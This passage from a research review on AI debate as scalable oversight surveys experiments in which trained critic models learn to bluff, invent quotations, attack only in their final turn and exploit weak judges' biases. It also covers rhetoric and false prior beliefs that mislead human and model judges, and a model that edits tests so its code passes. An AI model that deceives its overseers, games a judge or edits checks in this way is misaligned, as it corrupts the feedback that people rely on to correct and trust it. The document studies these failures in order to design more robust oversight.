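The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with the proposer, and Michael described the arrangement as "a scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces opposition with cooperation. Two models start with different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question. On each turn, they look for the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depends, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then decides.

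The researchers tested this on 620 questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. In the debate condition, neither model could change its answer. The figures below are averages over two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers without help | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
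| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Cooperation did better, but the judge contributed little. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result mainly shows that two models both aiming for the right answer can often agree on it. Cooperation still did slightly worse than if the judge had always accepted the better model's answer.

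Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap, which a judge that accepts every agreement cannot escape. They also assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. The advantage over debate did not hold with stronger judges, where debate did better by about three to four points.

None of the models in this experiment learned from the judge's verdicts. If they had, and the judge accepted nearly everything they agreed on, they would have been rewarded for agreeing whether or not the answer was right. Two copies of one policy could then learn to agree on whatever was easiest to write. Having the models oppose each other removes that reward, but comparing single verdicts cannot measure this benefit.

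Telling a critic to be fair does not ensure that it will be, either. In most of their runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be honest, confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws. But it was still rewarded for winning, and it ended up attacking and nitpicking just as it did when told to oppose the proposer.

A different reward might allow honest agreement without making it the easiest way to win. Elasky and colleagues propose giving no reward when the proposer and critic agree, and penalizing both if the judge finds both wrong. Otherwise, rewards and penalties would depend on who wins the disagreement. This scheme needs a judge that will reject an answer both debaters support, because a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would seldom impose the penalty. Elasky and colleagues hope to train models under both this scheme and the zero-sum one, which would show whether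 a critic that is free to agree still looks for flaws once its reward depends on the judge.

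## What happens when the critic learns to bluff?

When the critic learns to bluff, the judge starts rejecting correct answers, but the policy can still become more accurate. Wells and colleagues saw both effects in the same training runs. Their critic was rewarded when the judge rejected an answer, so it could earn reward on a correct answer only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw the same behaviour and had to limit critique length to contain it.

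### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

Wells and colleagues call their game propose-critique-decide. The proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge rules on it. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic responds again, so the critic has the last word in both versions. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, played both proposer and critic. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition questions. One set of runs used a much weaker judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and another used the debaters' own model as the judge.

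The researchers also trained the proposer without a critic, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the ground truth. They expected the first run to give a lower bound on debate's accuracy and the second an upper bound. With the Llama judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate finished between those two runs. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, because that judge could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start and a critic could add little.

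Meanwhile, in the longer debate with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but it was slower and smaller.

The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. For example, it would complain that a solution fell short of a complete proof, although the proposer was scored on its final answer. In the longer debate, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy. The proposer could not rebut the criticism because it came after the proposer's last turn.

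The gain in accuracy is tentative. It comes from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the judge alone. They also didn't test a critic that wasn't trained during the run, so they can't say how much of the gain came from training the critic. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so repeats are expensive but possible. The evidence for bluffing is stronger, because bluffing appeared with both judges and follows directly from the critic's reward.

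### Longer critiques and invented quotations

Kenton and colleagues first tried debate with no limit on the critic's visible output. Critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, according to their blog post.

A judge that rejected right and wrong answers equally often would stop the policy from improving but would not by itself make it worse, so something else must have contributed to the collapse. Either wrong answers survived the critic's attacks more often than right ones, or training the critic damaged the weights it shared with the proposer. The preliminary runs don't show which.

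The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. Wells and colleagues capped each turn at 768 tokens, which is very roughly 575 words, or almost four times the highest of these limits.

Word limits did not make the critic honest. It often pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the policy's accuracy stayed stable.

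A careful judge can reject a bluff, as one example shows. The problem asked which values of *x* make log<sub>2</sub> *x*, 1 + log<sub>4</sub> *x* and log<sub>8</sub> 4*x* a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic objected that the proposer had applied a test for geometric sequences to every case, even though the test works only if the first term isn't zero.

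The objection fails, though it sounds serious, because the first term is zero only when *x* is 1. The three numbers are then 0, 1 and 2/3, and no ratio turns 0 into 1. The proposer had already checked this case, and the judge checked it again before rejecting the objection. The critic missed a better quibble at *x* = 1/4, where the numbers are −2, 0 and 0, and these form a geometric sequence only if the ratio is allowed to be zero.

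Bluffs worked much better on the weakened judge. Against this judge, the critic in two-turn debates routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and it put its claims in bold type and capital letters. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes, which are easy to show to a judge that can't follow the mathematics.

Instructions did not prevent any of this. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The reward also overrode the critic's instructions to be honest.

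### Why bluffing pays

The critic got no reward for conceding in either experiment, and its incentive to bluff gets stronger as the proposer improves. When the proposer is right 65% of the time, the critic sees about two correct answers for every wrong one, and at 95% it sees nineteen. Training compares several critiques of the same solution, and if the solution is correct, the critic can only learn which bluff works best. So as the proposer improves, the critic gets less and less practice at finding real flaws.

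This may help explain why the two experiments turned out differently. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of its problems before training. From the start, its critic would have had few real flaws to find. Kenton and colleagues' policy started on harder problems, which left more for an honest critic to find.

The order of turns also favours the critic, which can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every attack. If the critic speaks last, the proposer can't correct an invented quotation before the judge decides. A judge with enough time can look for the quoted words itself, but one that relies on length and tone won't.

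### How accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

In the selection model described earlier, a policy can improve even if the judge rejects most of its correct answers. Arcadia Alignment says of its own experiments that judge accuracy need not rise for the policy to improve, as long as the judge's scores are informative on average.

In the invented example below, the critic exposes the flaws it finds and bluffs the rest of the time, as in the earlier model. The critic can find a real flaw in 60% of wrong answers, and the judge upholds a real flaw 95% of the time. The policy is right 75% of the time. The rows differ only in how often bluffs succeed.

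| Bluffs that succeed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio of acceptance rates | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 39% | 2.3 | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% | 2.2 | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 11% | 1.8 | 37% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 28% |

Between the first row and the third, judge accuracy falls from 83% to 37%, but the ratio falls only from 2.3 to 1.8. In the selection model, the ratio determines how fast correct answers spread. One round of selection would raise the policy's accuracy from 75% to 87% in the first row and to 85% in the third. In the last row, bluffing works as well as pointing out real flaws, so selection doesn't improve the policy.

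The selection model, however, understates the harm done by bluffing critics. Wells and colleagues' training algorithm subtracts the average reward in each group of answers instead of dividing by it. How strongly training favours correct answers then depends on the difference between the acceptance rates, which shrinks from 51 percentage points in the first row to 9 in the third. The policy would still shift towards correct answers, but less than a fifth as strongly.

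Bluffing can also make real objections less convincing, an effect the table leaves out. Arcadia Alignment's critics, which had no private reasoning, often put forward several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had become suspicious. If similar distrust lowered the judge's response to real flaws in the third row from 95% to 80%, the ratio would drop to 1.0 and learning would stop.

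### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues think a lying critic is acceptable because they deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible for innocent and guilty clients alike. An answer that survives the critic's attack has passed a demanding test. Wells and colleagues acknowledge this argument but think the exploitation of the judge may be their most important observation.

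The two teams' views are closer than this suggests. Kenton and colleagues were disappointed by their critic, which relied on capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. They list its behaviour as one of the main problems to fix.

Most of the accuracy results support tolerating a critic that bluffs. Wells and colleagues' policy kept improving as its critic became less honest. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues' policy did better against a bluffing critic than with no critic, and telling the critic to mislead the judge barely changed the policy's peak accuracy. The exception is the collapse without word limits, which shows that tolerance must be conditional. Lies do little harm to the policy as long as real flaws remain clearly more persuasive than bluffs. The attorney comparison obscures this condition, because courts allow a lawyer to argue for a guilty client but not to forge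 evidence.

Deploying only the proposer's answers also doesn't discard what the critic learned, because in both experiments one set of weights played both roles. The model that writes the deployed answers has therefore also been rewarded for deception. In their case for debate, Kenton and colleagues worry mainly that inaccurate rewards might generalize badly: a model rewarded for subverting its user's intent, for example by editing the tests that its code must pass, might start to misbehave more generally. A reward for inventing quotations could have the same effect. Neither team measured whether learning to bluff as a critic made the model less honest as a proposer.

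The critic's honesty matters more if developers run debates after training, which Kenton and colleagues suggest they could sometimes do to catch bad behaviour in a deployed model. With the numbers in the table's first row, 67% of the answers that the judge rejects are wrong, so a rejection is a useful warning. With those in the third row, only 27% of rejected answers are wrong, compared with 25% of all answers, so a critic that was good enough for training would be almost useless for detecting errors after deployment.

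Bluffing also makes training harder to monitor. Wells and colleagues note that a developer could periodically test the judge on a few problems with known answers. The judge's accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the policy is still learning, because accuracy is low in both the third and fourth rows of the table and the policy is still learning in only one of them. The developer would have to compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers instead.

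There are also reasons to be cautious about Wells and colleagues' result. They used a small judge and problems that their policy could mostly solve, which gave the critic many chances to bluff and few to be useful. The decline was slower with the Qwen judge, which suggests that a better judge can delay it. But the critic's reward was the same in both cases, and nothing in it would stop the decline.

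### What a word limit costs

A word limit prevents the critic from winning by length alone, but it also prevents long explanations of real flaws. In the earlier example about the smallest value of *EF*, the critic used about 70 words and asserted without proof that a cubic equation had only one real root. The judge supplied the several lines of missing algebra. The limit had moved part of the work from the stronger model to the weaker one, and the weakened judge, limited to 50 words, could not have done it.

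Another invented example shows how this could affect training. Suppose a word limit cuts the success rate of bluffs from 80% to 30% but also makes half the flaws the critic can find too long to explain. If the other numbers in the table stay the same, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grows from 9 percentage points to about 20. The verdicts become more informative overall, so the limit looks like a clear improvement.

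The limit has a drawback for wrong answers whose errors take more than 150 words to explain. Without the limit, the judge accepts 5% of these answers and 20% of correct ones, so training gradually removes them. With the limit, the critic can only bluff against them, and the judge accepts 70% of them, the same as for correct answers, so training no longer removes them. The policy could become more accurate on average but keep making these errors.

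Kenton and colleagues recognize this drawback, but it would be hard to see in their results. Competition problems have short solutions, and one unattainable value or missed case is often enough to refute a solution. The runs with 50 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, which suggests that few flaws needed more than 50 words to explain. These results don't show what happens when a flaw needs 500, as it might in a long proof or in a program where two distant functions rely on conflicting assumptions.

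### Can better rules stop the bluffing?

Wells and colleagues propose two changes to the game, though they are unsure whether such changes will make it robust or just lead to subtler failures. One is to have both sides write their final statements simultaneously, so that the critic could no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's last defence.

Having both sides write their final statements simultaneously would not by itself stop a critic that agrees first and attacks later. The critic could save its objection for the final statement, and the proposer still couldn't answer it. To prevent this, the judge would also have to disregard any objection the critic hadn't raised earlier. Simultaneous statements also can't remove the critic's original advantage, because a critique has to come after the solution it criticizes.

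Letting the proposer respond last is simpler, and it helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. But a proposer that is wrong also gets to respond last, and in Arcadia Alignment's tests on formal proofs, rebuttals made the proposer less accurate.

The other proposal is to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. In a debate without ground truth, the same judge that believed the bluff has to decide whether the proposer has shown this. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious, even sound ones. The penalty helps only if the judge is better at recognizing a bluff once the proposer has pointed it out. That seems plausible for an invented quotation, which the judge can look up, and less so for a complaint that a proof lacks rigour. In *RLAC*, an external validator rejected false objections, but most tasks that need a judge have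 no such validator.

A penalty also makes little sense for a critic that has to attack every answer, because it would be penalized whenever the answer was right. The critic needs to be free to agree. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree, and most of them disputed only a few percent of right answers, but nobody had trained those critics to win. Critics trained to win are unlikely to keep agreeing if agreement earns nothing. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone.

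Combining the two changes gives agreement a value, but it also makes the critic cautious. Suppose the critic earns 1 for a real flaw, loses *c* for a spurious one and gets 0 for agreeing. Even with a judge that always recognizes the difference, the critic should attack only if its probability of being right is above

*c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so a critic that is 60% sure of a flaw does best by agreeing. Elasky and colleagues' critics endorsed many wrong answers even with no penalty. Under a harsher penalty, critics would bluff less but also stay silent more often, and the errors that got through would tend to be those the critic found hardest to confirm.

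## Can rhetoric and prior beliefs still mislead the judge?

Rhetoric and prior beliefs can both mislead human judges, even when an opponent argues the other side. Michael and colleagues classified the judges' mistakes in debates about stories the judges couldn't see. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Kovařík and Carey warned in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might find one in the software that runs the debate.

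### Detective stories with one side manipulated

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) tested how far rhetoric alone could move a verdict, using short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a high-school quarterback disappears, and his mother says she found his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter. She is lying, because the lunch is in his school locker. She had called him home and locked him in the TV room.

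One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, in this case the quarterback. The judges hadn't read the story. Each debater presented facts, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal. They could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known bias. They anchored the judge on information given early, made the speeches longer, added logical fallacies or used technical-sounding jargon. Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones (two versions of each manipulation for each side), for a total of 68 debates.

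Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the two sides were evenly matched, that would raise the manipulated side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. The true and false sides received the same manipulations, so the shift came from style rather than correctness. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, but only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length.

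The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it swung at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6-point effect is therefore larger than an average piece of rhetoric would produce. This selection matters less for predicting the effects of training, because training also selects whatever sways the judge.

A more serious limit is that the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so its rebuttal answered the original argument, not the manipulated version. A live opponent could have named the fallacy or put the jargon into plain words. The experiment shows that rhetoric sways people who hear both sides, but not whether it still does when the opponent challenges it.

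Some judges seemed more resistant. The 30% who could say which side was manipulated chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence, such as a lunch in a locker, were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Neither comparison shows what caused the difference. In the first, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

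Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of each, so this gap could partly reflect which cases were easier to argue. But the two figures average only about 52%, so the true side had almost no advantage against the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed.

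### Judges who start with a belief

Researchers need to know what a judge believed before a debate to tell whether the judge learned anything from it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people seemed to benefit from a model's help (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026). They suggest that the result likely arose partly because people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

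In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after the debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft might accept that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides for three rounds of up to 100 words, with no hidden source to quote.

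The study collected 507 human judgments across several set-ups. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

The gain is less certain than it looks. People who guess twice tend towards 50% accuracy, so a group that starts at 41.3% may improve a little without learning anything. The percentages are also consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. When judges answered a related question instead of the one debated, 58.4% were right, which was also not significantly above chance.

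Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, collected more data and chose a subject on which people hold firmer views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Even mainstream beliefs can lead to mistakes; for example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

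GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, using reference sources. Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of them kept the right answer.

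The table shows how judges changed their minds, grouped by their confidence before the session on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers lost, debate | Right answers lost, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
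| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate was clearly better than consultancy at keeping judges from abandoning right answers. It did not correct significantly more wrong answers at any level of confidence, and two thirds of the judges who were confidently wrong stayed wrong.

### Model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with model judges. In some runs, they gave the judge a prior belief by telling it to adopt a general view of the topic. Half of these views were true and half were false.

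| Judge | Planted beliefs | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (*p* = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 53.8% | 60.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 51.5% | 52.5% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 52.3% | 50.8% | No |

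The averages for the last two judges combine two opposite effects. Debate made GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when they held a true belief and less accurate when they held a false one. Among GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Carro and colleagues note that their instructions may have conflicted, because they told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong reasons. Some of the judges' resistance to changing their beliefs may therefore have come from following the first instruction.

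Among the judges that did badly without planted beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma 3 4B may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because they didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters.

A legal study also suggests that model judges may be highly persuadable, according to PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026). The researchers had models argue opposite sides of court cases before 20 model judges and repeated the procedure 24,000 times, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* (2026) describes. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so any preference for one advocate had to come from its arguments and not from the judge's view of the case. Unlike the emphatic critics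 that swayed Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, these debaters had no training against the judges.

### How debate can help judges and still reward rhetoric

The Brown experiment and Carro and colleagues' experiment don't contradict each other, because Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after a debate, while Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues compared different versions of the same debate. The judges and tasks were different, but to illustrate how the figures could combine, suppose the right side wins 57.6% of debates when nobody manipulates the judge, and manipulation gives either side 8.6 points.

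| Who uses manipulative rhetoric | Right side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 57.6% |
| Right side only | 66.2% |
| Wrong side only | 49.0% |
| Both sides | 57.6% |

Over many training steps, both debaters would probably learn the rhetoric, because it works on almost any question. In self-play, its advantage would then largely cancel out, and being right would still help a debater win.

The effects of rhetoric don't cancel out if it helps wrong answers more than right ones. A debater with no evidence may gain much more from a fallacy than one with decisive evidence. The effects also don't cancel out if only one role can use a trick, as when a critic speaks last. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues told their debaters which strategies to use and didn't test whether training would produce them, so their 8.6 points are not an upper limit. A trained debater could combine several tricks and discover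 new ones, though a trained opponent could learn to expose them.

A judge's existing false beliefs are harder to counter than rhetoric, because both debaters can learn to write persuasively, but a false belief helps only the debater who argues for it.

Rahman and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when this would matter. Suppose their rates for strongly confident judges held for every claim. If a share *w* of the judges start out wrong, the share who are right after the debate is

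0.869(1 − *w*) + 0.333*w*.

When the share of judges who confidently hold the same false belief (*w*) exceeds about 69%, fewer than half of all judges would be right after the debate, so a policy would earn more reward by agreeing with the false belief than by telling the truth. If the judges had low confidence, 61.5% of them would be right after the debate even if they had all started with the false belief.

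The average gain that Carro and colleagues found can't rule out this problem, because they balanced true and false beliefs and didn't train the debaters on the verdicts. Their result implies that human verdicts can carry useful information at the start of training. But as training continued, the policy could become more accurate on most questions while learning the popular mistake on the rest.

### Steering towards the judge's blind spots

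Debaters can make a judge's systematic error more damaging by choosing what the judge has to decide. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) concerns debates that narrow a dispute, round by round, to a single sub-claim. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that asking the judge again removes most random mistakes but not systematic ones. A debater can therefore try to steer the dispute towards questions that the judge always gets wrong.

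Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 1% of questions, scattered at random. If a dishonest debater could end the dispute on any one of 100 claims, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. With 300 claims, it would be 95%. An opponent can steer away from these claims, so the real risk is lower, but the judge's 99% accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the questions that trained debaters will choose.

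The post describes a rule that requires the proposer's case to survive some judge errors. The critic may overwrite the judge's answers to a small set of questions, making up at most a share *ε* of some agreed collection. With perfect players, the proposer wins exactly when it has an argument that doesn't depend on any such set of answers, so it can't win through a single mistake by the judge.

The rule needs an agreed collection of questions, which is hard to choose. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but training could concentrate the debates on strange questions within that 1%. The rule can also prevent a correct proposer from winning. A commenter on the post pointed out that the critic might use its allowance on exactly the few answers that matter to the dispute.

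The same commenter asked how anyone could measure *ε* without knowing the right answers. The reply suggested having larger expert teams spend more time on the questions, which works only in some cases. Otherwise, a developer could raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The post's defender conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the allowance by how high *ε* can go while the system still makes useful progress, rather than by what is safe.

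### Would a jury help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose replacing the single judge with a diverse jury. The selection model from earlier in the report shows why the jury's diversity matters more than its size. In that model, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 95% of convincing errors, so the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers grew by a factor of 1.056 every round.

Three judges with the same weaknesses, voting independently, would accept 97.2% of correct answers and 99.3% of convincing errors by majority. The errors would still spread, but more slowly, by a factor of about 1.021 per round. Suppose instead that the judges have different weaknesses. Each accepts 90% of correct answers, but the errors fool one judge 95% of the time and the other two only 40% of the time. The majority would then accept 61.6% of the errors, and training would remove them.

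A policy could still find errors that fool most of the jury, so a jury reduces the number of errors that are rewarded but may not eliminate them.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of models, and report the largest gains when people voted. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the rise came from hearing the debate. Compared with individual judges, simple voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. Letting people discuss the case afterwards didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

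A judge's confidence could also be useful without a jury. Keeping only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A developer could train on only those verdicts, although debaters might then learn to make judges confident.

A jury of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs went from 50.5% to 53.8% accuracy by majority vote, which was not a significant gain, and a jury of seven did not do significantly better. This is a severe test because the researchers gave the majority a false belief in half the juries, and voting could only reproduce that majority's view unless the debate changed some jurors' answers.

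When identical models had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judges tended to join the majority, and those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006). Those judges also had different demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the mix of personas could explain the improvement.

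*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found almost no benefit from voting in a simpler task without debaters. The researchers gave 16 small models the reference answer and asked them whether a solution was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, compared with 89.61% for the best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges.

They attribute this to shared mistakes. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance in the share of wrong votes is

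*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

If the judges' errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), using three judges instead of one cuts the variance by two thirds. If *ρ* = 0.8, three judges cut it by only 13% and seven by 17%. Adding judges with the same blind spots soon stops being worthwhile.

The five best judges all came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so Laddha and colleagues' result is only weak evidence against diverse juries. But even a diverse jury may share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that different models' mistakes are becoming more similar.

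Carro and colleagues did not test independent voting by different models, the arrangement that the selection example favours. They also used fixed statements and untrained debaters, so they measured how juries handle typical arguments. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury withstand the worst claim a debater can steer it towards. Testing that would mean training debaters against a mixed jury and checking whether they find errors that most of its members share.

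## Do cross-examination and recursion pin down a false argument?

In theory, cross-examination and recursion can pin down a false argument, but hardly anyone has tested them with language models. Recursion narrows a debate, round by round, to one disputed claim that decides the outcome. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which makes it risky for the opponent to change its story. Researchers at OpenAI worked out detailed rules for both in 2019, after unstructured debates between people kept failing.

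### Why free argument failed

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

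At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The debates didn't work reliably, even after the researchers brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

Honest debaters had trouble getting clear answers from dishonest ones. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand and added a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

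Dishonest debaters also controlled the framing by breaking a problem down in a misleading way and then filling in the pieces with claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they built their own. Under the new rules, both sides therefore presented their cases at the same time and then attacked each other's.

Barnes later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that closer reading wouldn't solve the problem. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the physics can't tell which alleged mistake to examine. The debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

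### Recursion step by step

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, a debate runs as follows:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, using at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater objects to any of the other's claims, or to the way those claims fit together.
3. The other side concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
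4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

The judge never has to weigh the two original cases against each other. In the earlier dispute over the primes up to 100, for example, the judge only had to decide whether 99 is prime.

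Someone has to choose which objection to pursue. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, as a worst case. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a different rule, under which either debater can choose by giving up a small part of their score. Suppose winning earns 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05. A critic who knows where the flaw is can make seven choices and still finish with 0.65, while a critic with no flaw to find only loses points. The deduction has to be small enough for the length of the debate, because 30 choices at this rate would lose even a winning critic more than the point they earned.

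A debater's concession turned out to be a poor sign that the objection was right. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when the opponent raises a false but plausible objection that would win 20% of the time if debated. Challenging it lowers the honest debater's chance to 80%, because the new round decides the whole debate. If conceding would lower that chance only to 85%, the honest debater does better to concede, even though the objection is false. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that conceded objections were probably valid, but said they were fairly sure this wasn't quite the right rule.

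Judges also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could trust whatever both sides accepted and rule against anyone they caught lying. This assumption is enough to make honesty the best strategy if complete honesty beats every kind of dishonesty, but it may not help models early in training, when both sides are partly dishonest and neither gains anything by lying a little less. A commenter on the write-up suggested that judges would usually catch the more blatant liar first, which would still push both sides towards honesty as long as judges didn't reward nitpicking about irrelevant slips.

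### How an ambiguous word survives recursion

Recursion created a new problem, because a short claim taken out of context can have several meanings. Suppose a debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims: there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10.

The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the critic attacks the first count, and 5 and 7 if the critic attacks the second. Either way, the last round contains a correct list, so a judge who looks only at that round accepts a false total. The argument fails on any reading of "between", but where it fails depends on the reading.

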